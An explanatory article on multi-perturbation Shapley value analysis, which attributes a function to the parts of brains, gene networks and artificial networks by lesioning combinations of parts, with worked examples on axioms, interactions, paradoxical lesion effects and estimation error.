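# Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis: measuring what each part contributes, from brain lesions to deep networks

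## Why is damaging one part at a time not enough?

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) measures how much each part of a system contributes to something the system does. An investigator damages or switches off many combinations of parts, measures how well the system performs each time, and uses the results to calculate each part's contribution. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method for nervous systems and computer models of them. Its name refers to the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Researchers have since used the method to study yeast genes, stroke patients and artificial neural networks.

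An *element* is any part that an investigator can damage or switch off separately, such as a brain region, a fibre tract, a gene, a neuron or a single connection between neurons. A *lesion* removes or silences an element. In medicine the word means an injury, but here it also covers cooling a patch of cortex, burning out a cell with a laser, deleting a gene, or setting an artificial neuron's output to zero. A lesion can also leave the element active. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) randomized when an artificial neuron fired but kept its average firing rate, which removed only the pattern in its signals. A *configuration* is a particular set of lesioned elements, with all the others intact. Ten elements have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, configurations, including the one with no lesions.

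### Lesions and recordings

In lesion inference, an investigator infers that a part of the brain had a role in an ability because a person or animal lost that ability after the part was damaged. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost almost all speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that the region served speech. Later investigators made lesions in animals, and many lesions are now reversible. Cooled cortex recovers when it warms up, and transcranial magnetic stimulation (magnetic pulses through the skull) can briefly disrupt a region in a healthy volunteer.

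The alternative is to record the intact brain's activity with electrodes or a scanner. An experimenter can use the firing of single cells in the supplementary motor area, for example, to work out when a person moves a finger, but those cells may not cause the movement. They might fire because the movement has begun, or because some third structure drives both them and the finger. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeat the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that someone who intervenes in a system can separate its causes from things that merely vary with them. Similarly, in genetics, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) point out in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that how strongly a cell expresses a gene is sometimes a poor guide to what the gene does there.

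Lesion evidence also figures in an old dispute about whether functions are localized in the brain. On the localized view, particular cells or areas do particular jobs. At the extreme, a single neuron, the "grandmother cell", represents a single concept. On the distributed view, a function emerges from many simple elements working together. The psychologist Karl Lashley, who wrote *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), gave this side the term equipotentiality, which at its extreme means that every element contributes equally. A severe deficit after one small lesion seems to support localization, while evidence that many elements matter to one task seems to support distribution. Both interpretations depend on the size of the deficit being a fair measure of what the lesioned part was doing.

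### What two elements can hide

Most lesion studies judge each element by the deficit that follows when it alone is lesioned. This procedure, called single-lesion analysis, can go wrong even in a system with only two elements. The table gives the performance of three imaginary systems, each with elements A and B, on a scale from 0 (function lost) to 1 (normal).

| System | Both intact | Only A lesioned | Only B lesioned | Both lesioned |
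|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partners | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Single-lesion analysis fills in the first three columns of figures and never the last.

When A and B back each other up, damaging either one alone does not impair the function, so both appear to have no role in the analysis. Yet the function disappears when both are damaged. A person's two kidneys are a rough example. Kaufman and colleagues describe the same thing in genetics, where deleting a single gene often has little visible effect, possibly because the cell has a duplicate gene or an alternative pathway.

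Lesioning the partners one at a time produces the opposite error. Each lesion alone abolishes the function, so the two deficits add up to 200 per cent of it. A makes a difference only while B is intact, because the function is already lost once B is damaged.

Single lesions can also mislead when one part opposes another. Suppose part A only suppresses part B, which otherwise interferes with the function. Damaging A alone impairs the function, so A seems necessary, while damaging B alone has no effect, so B seems irrelevant. Yet when both are damaged, performance returns to normal. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. The classic example is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague reported in cats in 1966. A cat with damage to the visual cortex on one side stops responding to things in the opposite half of its visual field. A second lesion, in the superior colliculus (a midbrain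 structure) on the other side, at least partly restores the response.

Double dissociation, a more careful design, has the same problems. The investigator shows that a lesion of one region impairs behaviour X and spares Y, while a lesion of another region impairs Y and spares X, and concludes that the two regions contribute independently. But each lesion is still made alone, with everything else intact. A lesion can also disturb how distant regions work, even ones with no direct connection to it, an effect neurologists call diaschisis.

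Lesioning every element in turn can still give misleading results. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games it could still start. They found transistors whose loss stopped particular games and not others, and judged the result "grossly misleading", since a transistor performs a simple operation that belongs to no game in particular. Fakhar and Hilgetag take this as a reason to lesion in combinations, but it is not clear that combinations would have solved the problem. The complaint was partly that starting a game is the wrong level at which to describe a transistor, and it would apply equally to a larger set of lesions scored in the same way.

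### A network built to fool the methods

Nobody knows in advance what each part of the brain contributes, so it is hard to tell when a method is wrong. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, therefore designed an artificial network of ten neurons with features likely to mislead a method. The network's performance is the activity of neuron 10. Neurons 1 to 6 are spontaneously active. Some of the wiring is redundant, and neuron 10 feeds back into the rest of the network. Neuron 8 has an inactive and an active response curve, and it switches to the active one only if neurons 2 and 3 are both on.

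They then compared three ways of scoring the neurons. The first was the correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's performance, which is what a recording study would measure. It gave a high score to neuron 9, which has no influence on performance. The second was the drop in performance after lesioning each neuron alone. It failed to show the importance of neurons 4 to 6, which take part in redundant interactions. The third was their own method, the Performance Prediction Algorithm.

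The algorithm gives each neuron *i* a contribution *c<sub>i</sub>*. These contributions form a vector **c**, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. A second vector, **m**, has a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one, so the product **m·c** is the summed contribution of the intact neurons. A function *f* converts this sum into a predicted performance, *f*(**m·c**), expressed as a fraction of the undamaged network's performance.

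Suppose three neurons have contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lesioning the second gives **m** = (1, 0, 1) and **m·c** = 0.7. If *f* were a straight line through the origin, predicted performance would be 70 per cent of normal, but *f* can bend. If it stays close to 1 until the sum drops to 0.6 and then falls steeply, losing the second neuron barely reduces predicted performance, while losing the second and third together (a sum of 0.5) reduces it greatly. Allowing *f* to bend is how the algorithm accounts for backups. The main restriction on *f*, apart from smoothness, is that it must be monotone, meaning it never decreases as the sum grows.

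The best pair of **c** and *f* is the one that minimizes the average squared gap between prediction and measurement,

*E* = (1/2<sup>N</sup>) Σ<sub>**m**</sub> [*f*(**m·c**) − *P*<sub>**m**</sub>]²,

where *N* is the number of neurons and *P*<sub>**m**</sub> is the measured performance in configuration **m**, divided by that of the intact network. In practice the algorithm averages over a small training set of configurations. Since both **c** and *f* are unknown at the start, it improves them in turn:

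1. Start with random values for **c**.
2. Hold **c** fixed and plot measured performance against **m·c** for all the training configurations. Find the non-decreasing curve that lies closest to the points (isotonic regression) and smooth it. This is the new *f*.
3. Hold *f* fixed and adjust **c** to bring the predictions closer to the measurements. This amounts to training a perceptron, a single artificial neuron with **m** as its input, **c** as its weights and *f* as its output function. Rescale **c** afterwards.
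4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error settles or a set number of rounds has passed.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues trained the algorithm on 64 of the ten-neuron network's 1,024 configurations. These had either light damage (up to a 20 per cent chance of a lesion for each neuron) or almost total damage (above 90 per cent). The algorithm settled after ten rounds. On a test set of 230 configurations with every degree of damage, its predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with measured performance. The contributions also matched the wiring. Neurons 4 to 6 received credit, and so did neuron 10 for its slight feedback effect on the others. To measure that effect, the experimenters cut neuron 10 off from the rest of the network but kept recording its activity, because silencing it would have wiped out the performance measure.

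Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also tested their method on three networks that had evolved in simulation to steer artificial agents through foraging and navigation tasks, a less favourable test than a network designed for the method. In all three, a "command neuron" had emerged that switched the network between modes of behaviour, and the method assigned it a high contribution. Neurons that drove the agent's movements had a substantial contribution in the two agents that relied on feedback from them, but almost none in the agent with a position sensor. Predictions for 100 configurations of each network correlated with the measurements at 0.99 or better. However, the group checked the contributions against its own earlier analysis of how such networks work. It also expected that systems with more redundancy would need larger training sets, and conceded that some contrived systems would need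 very large ones.

### Where prediction falls short

The group developed the idea further in Aharonov, Segev and colleagues (2003), *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. They renamed the method functional contribution analysis but kept the principle that the right contributions are the ones that best predict performance after multiple lesions. The method's predictions on evolved networks were significantly better than those from single lesions.

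However, different contributions can predict the measurements equally well, as the backups in the table show. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 fit all four measurements exactly if *f* is 0 at a sum of 0 and has reached 1 by a sum of 0.5. Contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 also fit them exactly if *f* has instead reached 1 by a sum of 0.1. The second fit gives A nine times the credit of B, even though A and B are interchangeable. Which fit the procedure finds can depend on the random values in step 1.

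The monotone *f* causes a separate problem. Restoring an element always shifts the sum by that element's contribution, so it may leave predicted performance unchanged in some contexts, but it can't raise it in one and lower it in another. A negative contribution can represent an element that only ever hinders. Contributions of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B fit the opponents in the table exactly, so even a simple Sprague effect can be represented. But no contribution can represent an element whose effect changes sign. For example, a pair of scales with equal weights in its two pans performs well if good performance means a level beam. Removing either weight tips the beam, but removing both leaves it level. Each weight therefore helps when the other is present and does harm when it is absent, and no choice of **c** with a monotone *f* reproduces those four measurements. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues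 stated the assumption openly, supposing that performance goes down as more important elements are lost.

That second difficulty follows from the algebra. Kaufman and colleagues, from the same group, say they prefer game theory to methods that minimize error for a reason closer to the first difficulty, which is that game theory rests on axioms and yields a unique assignment of contributions. An axiomatic definition sets out the conditions that any fair division of credit must meet and identifies the division that meets them all. One condition is that interchangeable elements receive equal shares, which rules out 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair of backups. Lloyd Shapley found the division for games in 1953, and Keinan and colleagues applied it to lesions.

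## How does the method divide a function among the parts?

Shapley studied coalitional games, in which any group of players can work together and each group earns a known payoff. Keinan and colleagues treated a lesion experiment as a coalitional game with the elements as its players. In any configuration, the intact elements form a *coalition*, *S*, and its payoff, *v*(*S*), is the system's measured performance. The full set of elements is *N*, so *v*(*N*) is the performance of the undamaged system. The empty set is ∅, so *v*(∅) is the performance that remains when every element has a lesion.

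Each game concerns one score on one task. A neuron may contribute a lot to one behaviour and nothing to another, so comparing two behaviours requires two scores for every configuration. The game also treats each element as either intact or lesioned, although many injuries are partial. Game theorists have proposed versions of the Shapley value for players who only partly belong to a coalition. Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, judge these versions impractical to compute or analyse statistically.

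### Averaging over orders

Take a coalition *S* that lacks element *i*. The *marginal contribution* of *i* to *S* is the change in performance when *i* joins:

Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*),

where *S* ∪ {*i*} is the coalition *S* with *i* added. Single-lesion analysis measures one of these quantities for each element, namely its marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. MSA uses its marginal contributions to every other coalition as well, and therefore needs a rule for averaging them.

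Shapley's rule is to imagine starting with a totally lesioned system and restoring its elements one at a time until it is whole. With *n* elements there are *n*! possible orders (*n* factorial, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), which makes 6 orders for three elements and 3,628,800 for ten. In a given order *R*, element *i* joins after some particular set of others, *S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*R*), and changes performance by its marginal contribution to that set. The element's *contribution*, or Shapley value, is the average of these changes over all the orders. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, write it as

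γ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*!) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*R*)),

with the sum running over every order *R*.

The orders are only a way of calculating. The formula assumes that performance depends on which elements are intact, not on the sequence of the lesions. If an animal recovers between two operations, the sequence may matter, and *v*(*S*) then has no single value. Because the same coalitions appear in many orders, ten elements require 1,024 measurements rather than 3.6 million. Even 1,024 is more than most laboratories can manage, so investigators usually predict the missing measurements or use a sample of orders.

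Ofir-Geva and colleagues also describe another way to calculate the same value. It first averages an element's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the same size, then takes the plain average of those results across all sizes, from no other elements to all *n* − 1 of them. The deficit after a single lesion therefore has a weight of only 1/*n*, or one eighth in a system of eight brain regions.

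### Three elements in full

Suppose a function needs element C and at least one of A and B. For example, C might be a motor nerve, and A and B two pathways that can each drive it. Performance is 1 when the function works and 0 when it doesn't, so it is 1 for the coalitions {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five.

Lesioning A alone changes nothing, because B takes over. Lesioning B alone also changes nothing, but lesioning C abolishes the function. Single-lesion analysis therefore assigns 0 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C. These values happen to add up to 1, the whole function, so an investigator could not tell from the total that anything was missing.

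The next table gives the change in performance as each element joins, in all six orders.

| Order of joining | Change when A joins | Change when B joins | Change when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

A makes a difference only when it joins after C and before B, which happens in one of the six orders. C makes a difference unless it comes first, because A or B is then already present, so it counts in four of the six orders. Averaging by coalition size gives the same answer for C. It adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 on average to a single element, and 1 to the other two together, and the average of 0, 1 and 1 is 4/6.

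Economists call this structure the glove game, which the encyclopedia article *Shapley value* includes as an example. Two players each own a right-hand glove, a third owns the only left-hand glove, and only a matching pair has value.

### Four conditions and one answer

Many other rules would also turn a table of performances into one number per element. Shapley justified his rule by showing that it is the only one that satisfies a set of four axioms.

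*Efficiency* is the condition that the contributions sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the difference between the performance of the intact system and that of the totally lesioned one. The Shapley value meets this condition because the changes in any single order add up to that difference. An investigator can therefore read each contribution as a share of the function, unlike the single-lesion deficits of the partners in the previous section, which summed to 200 per cent.

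Kaufman and colleagues define the game so that *v*(∅), the score with every element lesioned, is 0, and the contributions therefore sum to intact performance. In practice, a fully lesioned system does not always score zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag, who lesioned a network that played a video game, state that its contributions sum to the intact network's score of 337, so a contribution of 80 accounts for about 23 per cent of performance. But a player that picks its moves at random scores 148 in the same game. If the fully lesioned network also scored 148, the contributions would sum to 189, and a contribution of 80 would be 42 per cent of that. The ranking of the elements would stay the same, but their percentage shares depend on the fully lesioned system's score, which investigators seldom measure.

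*Symmetry* means that two elements have equal contributions if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. An element's name, position or cell type affects its contribution only if it affects performance.

Under the *null player* condition, an element has a contribution of zero if it never changes performance, whatever else is intact. Neuron 9 in the network that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues designed is an example, because its activity had no influence on performance even though it followed performance closely.

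An element with a contribution of zero may still affect performance. With the pair of scales from the previous section, adding the first weight lowers performance from 1 to 0, and adding the second raises it back to 1. Each weight therefore has marginal contributions of −1 and +1, which average to zero. Unlike the older method, MSA can handle an element whose effect changes sign, but a contribution of zero doesn't distinguish such an element from one that does nothing.

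The fourth condition, *additivity*, concerns scores that are themselves sums. If total performance is the sum of two scores, an element's contribution to the total is its contribution to one score plus its contribution to the other. The stroke scale that Zavaglia and colleagues analysed, for instance, adds up ratings of 11 separate items, among them language, arm movement and the visual field. A region's contributions to the 11 items would sum to its contribution to the total. (Fakhar and Hilgetag list only three axioms and use the word "additivity" for efficiency.)

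A simple system shows why these conditions allow only one division. Its performance is *a* if every element of a certain group is intact, and 0 otherwise. Elements outside the group never affect performance, so they receive nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares, which must sum to *a*. If the group has *k* elements, each receives *a*/*k*.

Any table of performances can be written in exactly one way as a sum of all-or-nothing terms like this one, some with negative amounts. Once the contributions to each term are fixed, additivity fixes the contributions to the whole. Kaufman and colleagues call the amounts *dividends* and use them in a companion method to find the groups of elements that matter most. They start with the smallest groups and work upwards. The dividend of a group is its performance minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it.

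In the three-element example, {A, C} and {B, C} each have a dividend of 1. These add up to 2 when all three elements are intact, but performance is only 1, so {A, B, C} has a dividend of −1. All the other dividends are 0. A receives half of the dividend of {A, C} and a third of the dividend of {A, B, C}, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. C belongs to all three groups and receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 4/6. These values match the averages over the six orders.

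Ofir-Geva and colleagues prefer a different set of axioms, which the economist Peyton Young published in 1985. It keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two conditions with *monotonicity*. If an element makes at least as much difference to every coalition in one game as in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large as in the second. Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only division that satisfies these axioms. Monotonicity is perhaps easier to accept for lesion data than additivity, because it would look like a mistake to give a region less credit in one task than in another when it matters more in every condition of the first task than in the same conditions of the second.

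### When equal shares hide opposite systems

Contributions alone cannot show how a system is organized, even one with two elements. If the elements are backups for each other, either one suffices, so whichever joins first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. If they are partners, both are necessary, so the first adds nothing and the second raises performance from 0 to 1. Each element joins first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/2 in both systems.

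To tell such systems apart, Kaufman and colleagues use a measure of *interaction* that they take from Keinan and colleagues. It compares what two elements contribute together with what each contributes when the other is missing:

*I*<sub>*ij*</sub> = γ<sub>(*ij*)</sub> − γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub> − γ<sub>*j*∖*i*</sub>.

The first term, γ<sub>(*ij*)</sub>, is the Shapley value of the pair when *i* and *j* count as one element, so that both are intact or both are lesioned. The second, γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub>, is the Shapley value of *i* in a smaller game in which *j* is always lesioned, and γ<sub>*j*∖*i*</sub> is the same with the roles swapped. A positive interaction is called *synergy*, since the pair contributes more than its members do separately. A negative one is called *redundancy*, or functional overlap. Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that information theory defines these two words differently, so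 results from the two fields are not directly comparable.

Together, the two backups contribute 1, and each also contributes 1 without the other, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The two partners also contribute 1 together, but neither contributes anything without the other, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

In the three-element example the third element has to be taken into account.

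| Pair | Pair as one element | First with second lesioned | Second with first lesioned | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |

When A and B count as one element, the function requires both that element and C, so each receives 1/2. With B lesioned, the function requires both A and C, so A again receives 1/2. B likewise receives 1/2 when A is lesioned. The interaction of A and B is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, which marks them as redundant. When A and C count as one element, that element can perform the function without B, so it receives the full 1. A receives 0 when C is lesioned, while C receives 1/2 when A is lesioned because it can still work with B. The interaction of A and C is therefore 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2. The interaction of B and C is also +1/2.

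The interaction can also be read, often more usefully, as the amount by which the contribution of *i* changes when *j* goes from lesioned to intact. This is because adding γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub> to *I*<sub>*ij*</sub> gives the contribution of *i* in a game where *j* is always intact. A contributes 1/2 when B is lesioned and nothing when B is intact. It contributes nothing when C is lesioned and 1/2 when C is intact.

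Kaufman and colleagues call an interaction of this last type *epistatic*, a word geneticists use when the effect of one gene depends on another. The measure is symmetric, so A has the same interaction with C as C has with A. But the dependence between two parts can be unequal. Here, A contributes nothing without C, while C still contributes 1/2 without A.

Interactions between pairs can miss an arrangement that involves three elements at once. For example, suppose a system scores 0 with nothing intact, 1 with any one or two of its three elements intact, and 2 with all three. Each element contributes 2/3. For any pair, the overlap when the third element is lesioned cancels the synergy when it is intact, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. A system in which each element adds 2/3 of a point regardless of the others has the same contributions and interactions. Only the original measurements,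 or the dividends, distinguish the two. Game theorists have extended the interaction measure to larger groups, but Fakhar and Hilgetag say MSA still lacks such an analysis in practice, because it takes a lot of computation and the results would be hard to interpret.

### A formal test for paradoxical lesion effects

Fakhar and Hilgetag turn the paradoxical lesion effect into a condition on two elements, where *j* is the site of the first lesion and *i* the site of the second, restorative one:

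γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub> < 0 and *I*<sub>*ij*</sub> + γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub> > 0.

The contribution of *i* is positive when *j* is intact and negative when *j* has a lesion. If *j* already has a lesion, removing *i* as well therefore improves performance.

Their verbal summary reverses the condition, with *i* disrupting performance when *j* is intact and improving it when *j* has a lesion. The formula must be correct, since removing *i* can undo the damage from losing *j* only if *i* does harm while *j* is missing. The formula also agrees with their explanation of the arrows in their diagram of these effects, and with the pair of connections they study next.

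The scales meet the condition. Each weight contributes −1 when the other is missing and +1 when the other is present, so their interaction is +2. This large interaction shows that both weights affect the scales, even though the average contribution of each is zero.

However, the opponents of the previous section, in which A only suppresses B, fail the test even though they show a simple Sprague effect. B's contribution is −1 when A is lesioned, as the condition requires, but 0 rather than positive when A is intact, because B then has no effect. The formal condition is thus narrower than the phenomenon it is meant to capture. Requiring only that γ<sub>*i*∖*j*</sub> be negative would include the opponents, but it would also include an element that does harm whether *j* is intact or not.

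In a larger system, both quantities are averages over the states of all the other elements. A pair can therefore satisfy the condition even if no restoration occurs when the rest of the system is healthy. A restoration that does occur when the rest is healthy can also disappear in the average. To find out whether a second lesion would help a particular patient, a clinician has to compare the specific configurations.

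Zavaglia and colleagues distinguish this restorative effect from an enhancing one, in which a person with damage to the nervous system outperforms healthy people. A single lesion can be enough to produce enhancement, if the lesioned element makes a negative marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others.

### Is a fair share the right thing to measure?

Fakhar and Hilgetag introduce the Shapley value with the example of colleagues who share their office's energy bill and want each to pay according to use. The example also shows where the method is open to dispute. The shares of the bill must add up to the total because somebody has to pay all of it, but there is no comparable reason why a brain function must divide into shares. Calling one division "fair" also applies a standard that economists devised for people with claims on a common payoff, which regions of cortex don't have.

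Ofir-Geva and colleagues mention two other standards, the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus, which give different answers. The Banzhaf value is an element's average marginal contribution when every coalition has equal weight, whatever its size. The nucleolus, which comes from bargaining, is the division that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. A coalition's shortfall is how much less its members receive than the coalition could earn by itself. The measures compare as follows in the three-element example.

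| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion deficit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Nucleolus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nucleolus agrees with the single lesions here. If A received anything, B and C together would receive less than the 1 they could earn without A, so C can play A and B off against each other until neither has anything left. That is reasonable for glove owners, who can choose their partners, but it is a poor guide to lesion data, because the lesioned elements cannot leave. A measure that gives backups no credit also has the same flaw that led people to lesion elements in combination.

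Ofir-Geva and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness with Young's theorem, which they consider a good reason to use the Shapley value for brain damage and ignore the alternatives. Kaufman and colleagues also hold that the axioms suit biological data. The theorem settles the matter for anyone who accepts the axioms, but some are more persuasive than others. Symmetry and the null player condition are difficult to reject, since a measure that broke either would contradict the measurements. Efficiency seems closer to a bookkeeping convention than to a fact about brains. It allows contributions to be expressed as percentages of the function, which is convenient, but the Banzhaf value gives it up and still satisfies Shapley's other three conditions.

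The averaging can also mislead in practice. A surgeon deciding whether to remove A from an otherwise healthy system needs to know that removing it will have no effect. A's contribution is 1/6 because the average includes states the patient may never be in. In a system of eight elements, half the weight in each contribution falls on configurations in which at least four of the other seven have lesions. If a brain that badly damaged works differently from a healthy one, results from those configurations are weak evidence about normal function.

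Isaac Meilijson, who helped devise MSA in 2004, shares some of this doubt. In the Ofir-Geva paper, he and his colleagues assume that patients with many damaged regions have a substantially different impairment from those with few. They regard very heavily lesioned configurations as redundant and expect predictions for them to add more noise than information. Their modified Shapley value therefore ignores coalitions below a chosen size, then adjusts the results so that they still sum to the score of the intact brain.

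The argument for the full average is that parts interact. Zavaglia and colleagues argue that brain functions emerge from interactions among many regions, so that, strictly speaking, only all the combinations of intact and injured regions reveal what each one contributes. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a seminar abstract on MSA, adds that manipulating one node may show that it influences another but does not show by how much. According to Fakhar and Hilgetag, the Shapley value ranks elements by their contribution to a function but does not show what computation any of them performs.

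These arguments are convincing against using single lesions as a general measure of involvement, because A and B do take part in the function and no experiment that lesions one element at a time could show it. The arguments are less convincing as a defence of this particular average. Every configuration can be informative without each coalition size deserving the same weight, and dropping the smallest coalitions is itself a choice of different weights. Investigators can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting the single-lesion deficit beside the contribution. For A the two figures are 0 and 1/6, and the gap is a sign that something else in the system can do what A does.

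## How is it computed when most combinations of lesions were never made?

The number of configurations doubles with every extra element, so the 52 areas on Brodmann's map of the human cortex have 2<sup>52</sup>, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Measuring them all at one per second would take about 143 million years. Msapy is an open software package for MSA, and its page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, gives this number of configurations as the reason to estimate contributions rather than calculate them exactly.

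Investigators handle the missing combinations in two ways. In *predicted MSA*, they train a statistical model on the combinations they have and use it to predict the results of the rest. In *estimated MSA*, they measure only the combinations that occur in a random sample of orderings of the parts. Predicted MSA suits animal experiments and patient records, where lesions are scarce and hard to choose. Estimated MSA requires the ability to lesion any combination of parts, including nearly all of them at once, which in practice means working on a computer model.

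### Filling in the missing measurements

Kaufman and colleagues used predicted MSA on two biological data sets. They had results for 21 of the 32 configurations of five yeast genes, and for 31 of the 256 configurations of eight pairs of neurons in a worm. They used a model to predict the other 11 and 225 results, then calculated the contributions as if the predictions were measurements.

Their model was projection pursuit regression, which adds up several curves, each a function of a different weighted sum of the intact elements. The weights only help predict performance for the missing configurations, unlike those in the Performance Prediction Algorithm, which were themselves the contributions. Two models that predict the same performance for every configuration therefore give the same contributions, even if their weights differ. But models that match all the measurements can still give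 different contributions if they disagree about the missing configurations.

Kaufman and colleagues checked the predictions with leave-one-out cross-validation. They hid one measured configuration, trained the model on the others, compared its prediction with the hidden result, and repeated this for every configuration. The predictions explained 79.6 per cent of the variance in the yeast data and between 65 and 80 per cent in the worm data, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking.

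Those figures leave a good deal of error in the individual predictions. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the contributions are more accurate, because each one averages many predictions. If the model is unbiased, meaning that it overshoots about as much as it undershoots, the errors tend to cancel. The size of the effect is easy to work out if the errors are also independent of one another. Suppose every entry in the table has an error with standard deviation σ. The error in a contribution then has standard deviation

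(σ/*n*) √(2 Σ<sub>*s*</sub> 1/C(*n*−1, *s*)),

where C(*n*−1, *s*) is the number of coalitions of *s* elements that can be formed from the other *n*−1, and *s* runs from 0 to *n*−1. For eight elements this comes to 0.28σ, so errors of 10 points in the predictions become errors of about 2.8 points in the contributions.

The reduction is smaller than one might expect from 256 predictions, because the Shapley value gives some configurations far more weight than others. About 82 per cent of the remaining variance comes from just four: the intact system, the fully lesioned system, the system with only this element lesioned, and the system with only this element intact. An investigator who can run a few more experiments should probably measure those. Results for the intact system and the single lesions are usually available already, but few animals could survive the other two configurations. Assuming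 that the errors are independent is also optimistic, since all the predictions come from one fitted model and their errors will tend to be correlated.

Averaging does nothing for a bias that always pushes an element's contribution the same way. If a model predicts performance 10 points too high whenever element *i* has a lesion, every marginal contribution of *i* comes out 10 points too low, and so does their average. (If it predicts 10 points too high for every configuration, no harm is done, because marginal contributions are differences.)

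The two backups show how such a bias can arise. Suppose an investigator has tested the intact system and each single lesion, and performance was 1 every time. Any reasonable model will predict 1 for the double lesion, although the true value is 0. Both elements then receive a contribution of 0 instead of 1/2, the same mistake single-lesion analysis makes. Cross-validation would not reveal the error, because any two of the three measurements predict the third perfectly.

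A good validation score is therefore evidence of accuracy only for configurations like those in the data. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that biological experiments seldom perturb many elements at once, and say their methods need more work to handle this. They also propose applying MSA to stroke patients. The choice of predictor matters even more there, because no experimenter chose the lesions.

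Prediction errors have a larger effect in their companion method, which calculates dividends. To calculate the dividend of a group of four elements, the method adds and subtracts the performances of all 16 coalitions within the group, each at full weight. Independent errors of 10 points in those performances would produce an error of about 40 points in the dividend. Kaufman and colleagues discard dividends that are small or not statistically significant, which removes some of this noise, but a large error can still look like a large dividend.

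### Sampling the orders

Estimated MSA makes no predictions. It averages an element's marginal contributions over some of the orders instead of all of them:

1. Measure the performance of the intact system.
2. Shuffle the elements into a random order.
3. Lesion the first element in that order and record how much performance drops. Keep it lesioned, lesion the second as well, and record the further drop. Continue until every element has a lesion.
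4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new random order, as many times as the budget allows.
5. Average the drops recorded for each element.

This procedure removes elements one at a time, whereas the exact definition restores them. The averages agree because every order is as likely as its reverse.

The system from the previous section needs C and at least one of A and B. If the order of removal is A, B, C, removing A leaves performance at 1, removing B lowers it to 0, and removing C leaves it at 0. The recorded drops are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These are poor estimates of the true contributions (1/6, 1/6 and 4/6), but they are unbiased, and averaging over more orders improves them.

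The standard error, *s*/√*m*, is the usual measure of the remaining uncertainty, where *m* is the number of orders sampled and *s* is the standard deviation of the element's drops across orders. A's drop is 1 in a sixth of all orders and 0 in the rest, so *s* is √(1/6 × 5/6), or 0.373. For C it is √(4/6 × 2/6), or 0.471.

| Orders sampled | Standard error for A (true value 0.167) | Standard error for C (true value 0.667) |
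|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
| 400 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| 1,600 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

With 100 sampled orders, the estimate for A falls between about 0.13 and 0.20 two-thirds of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Sampling is unnecessary in a system with only six possible orders, but the error shrinks in the same way in large systems.

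The number of elements does not appear in the formula, but 1,000 orders can be less adequate for 256 elements than for ten, because contributions shrink as more elements share one function. Suppose 256 interchangeable elements perform a function perfectly when at least 100 of them are intact, and not at all otherwise. In every order, a single lesion takes performance from 1 to 0, and each element is equally likely to be the one lesioned at that point. Each element's contribution is therefore 1/256, or 0.0039, and the standard error after 1,000 orders is 0.0020, about half the contribution. An investigator who ranked these elements would find many apparent differences among them, all due to chance.

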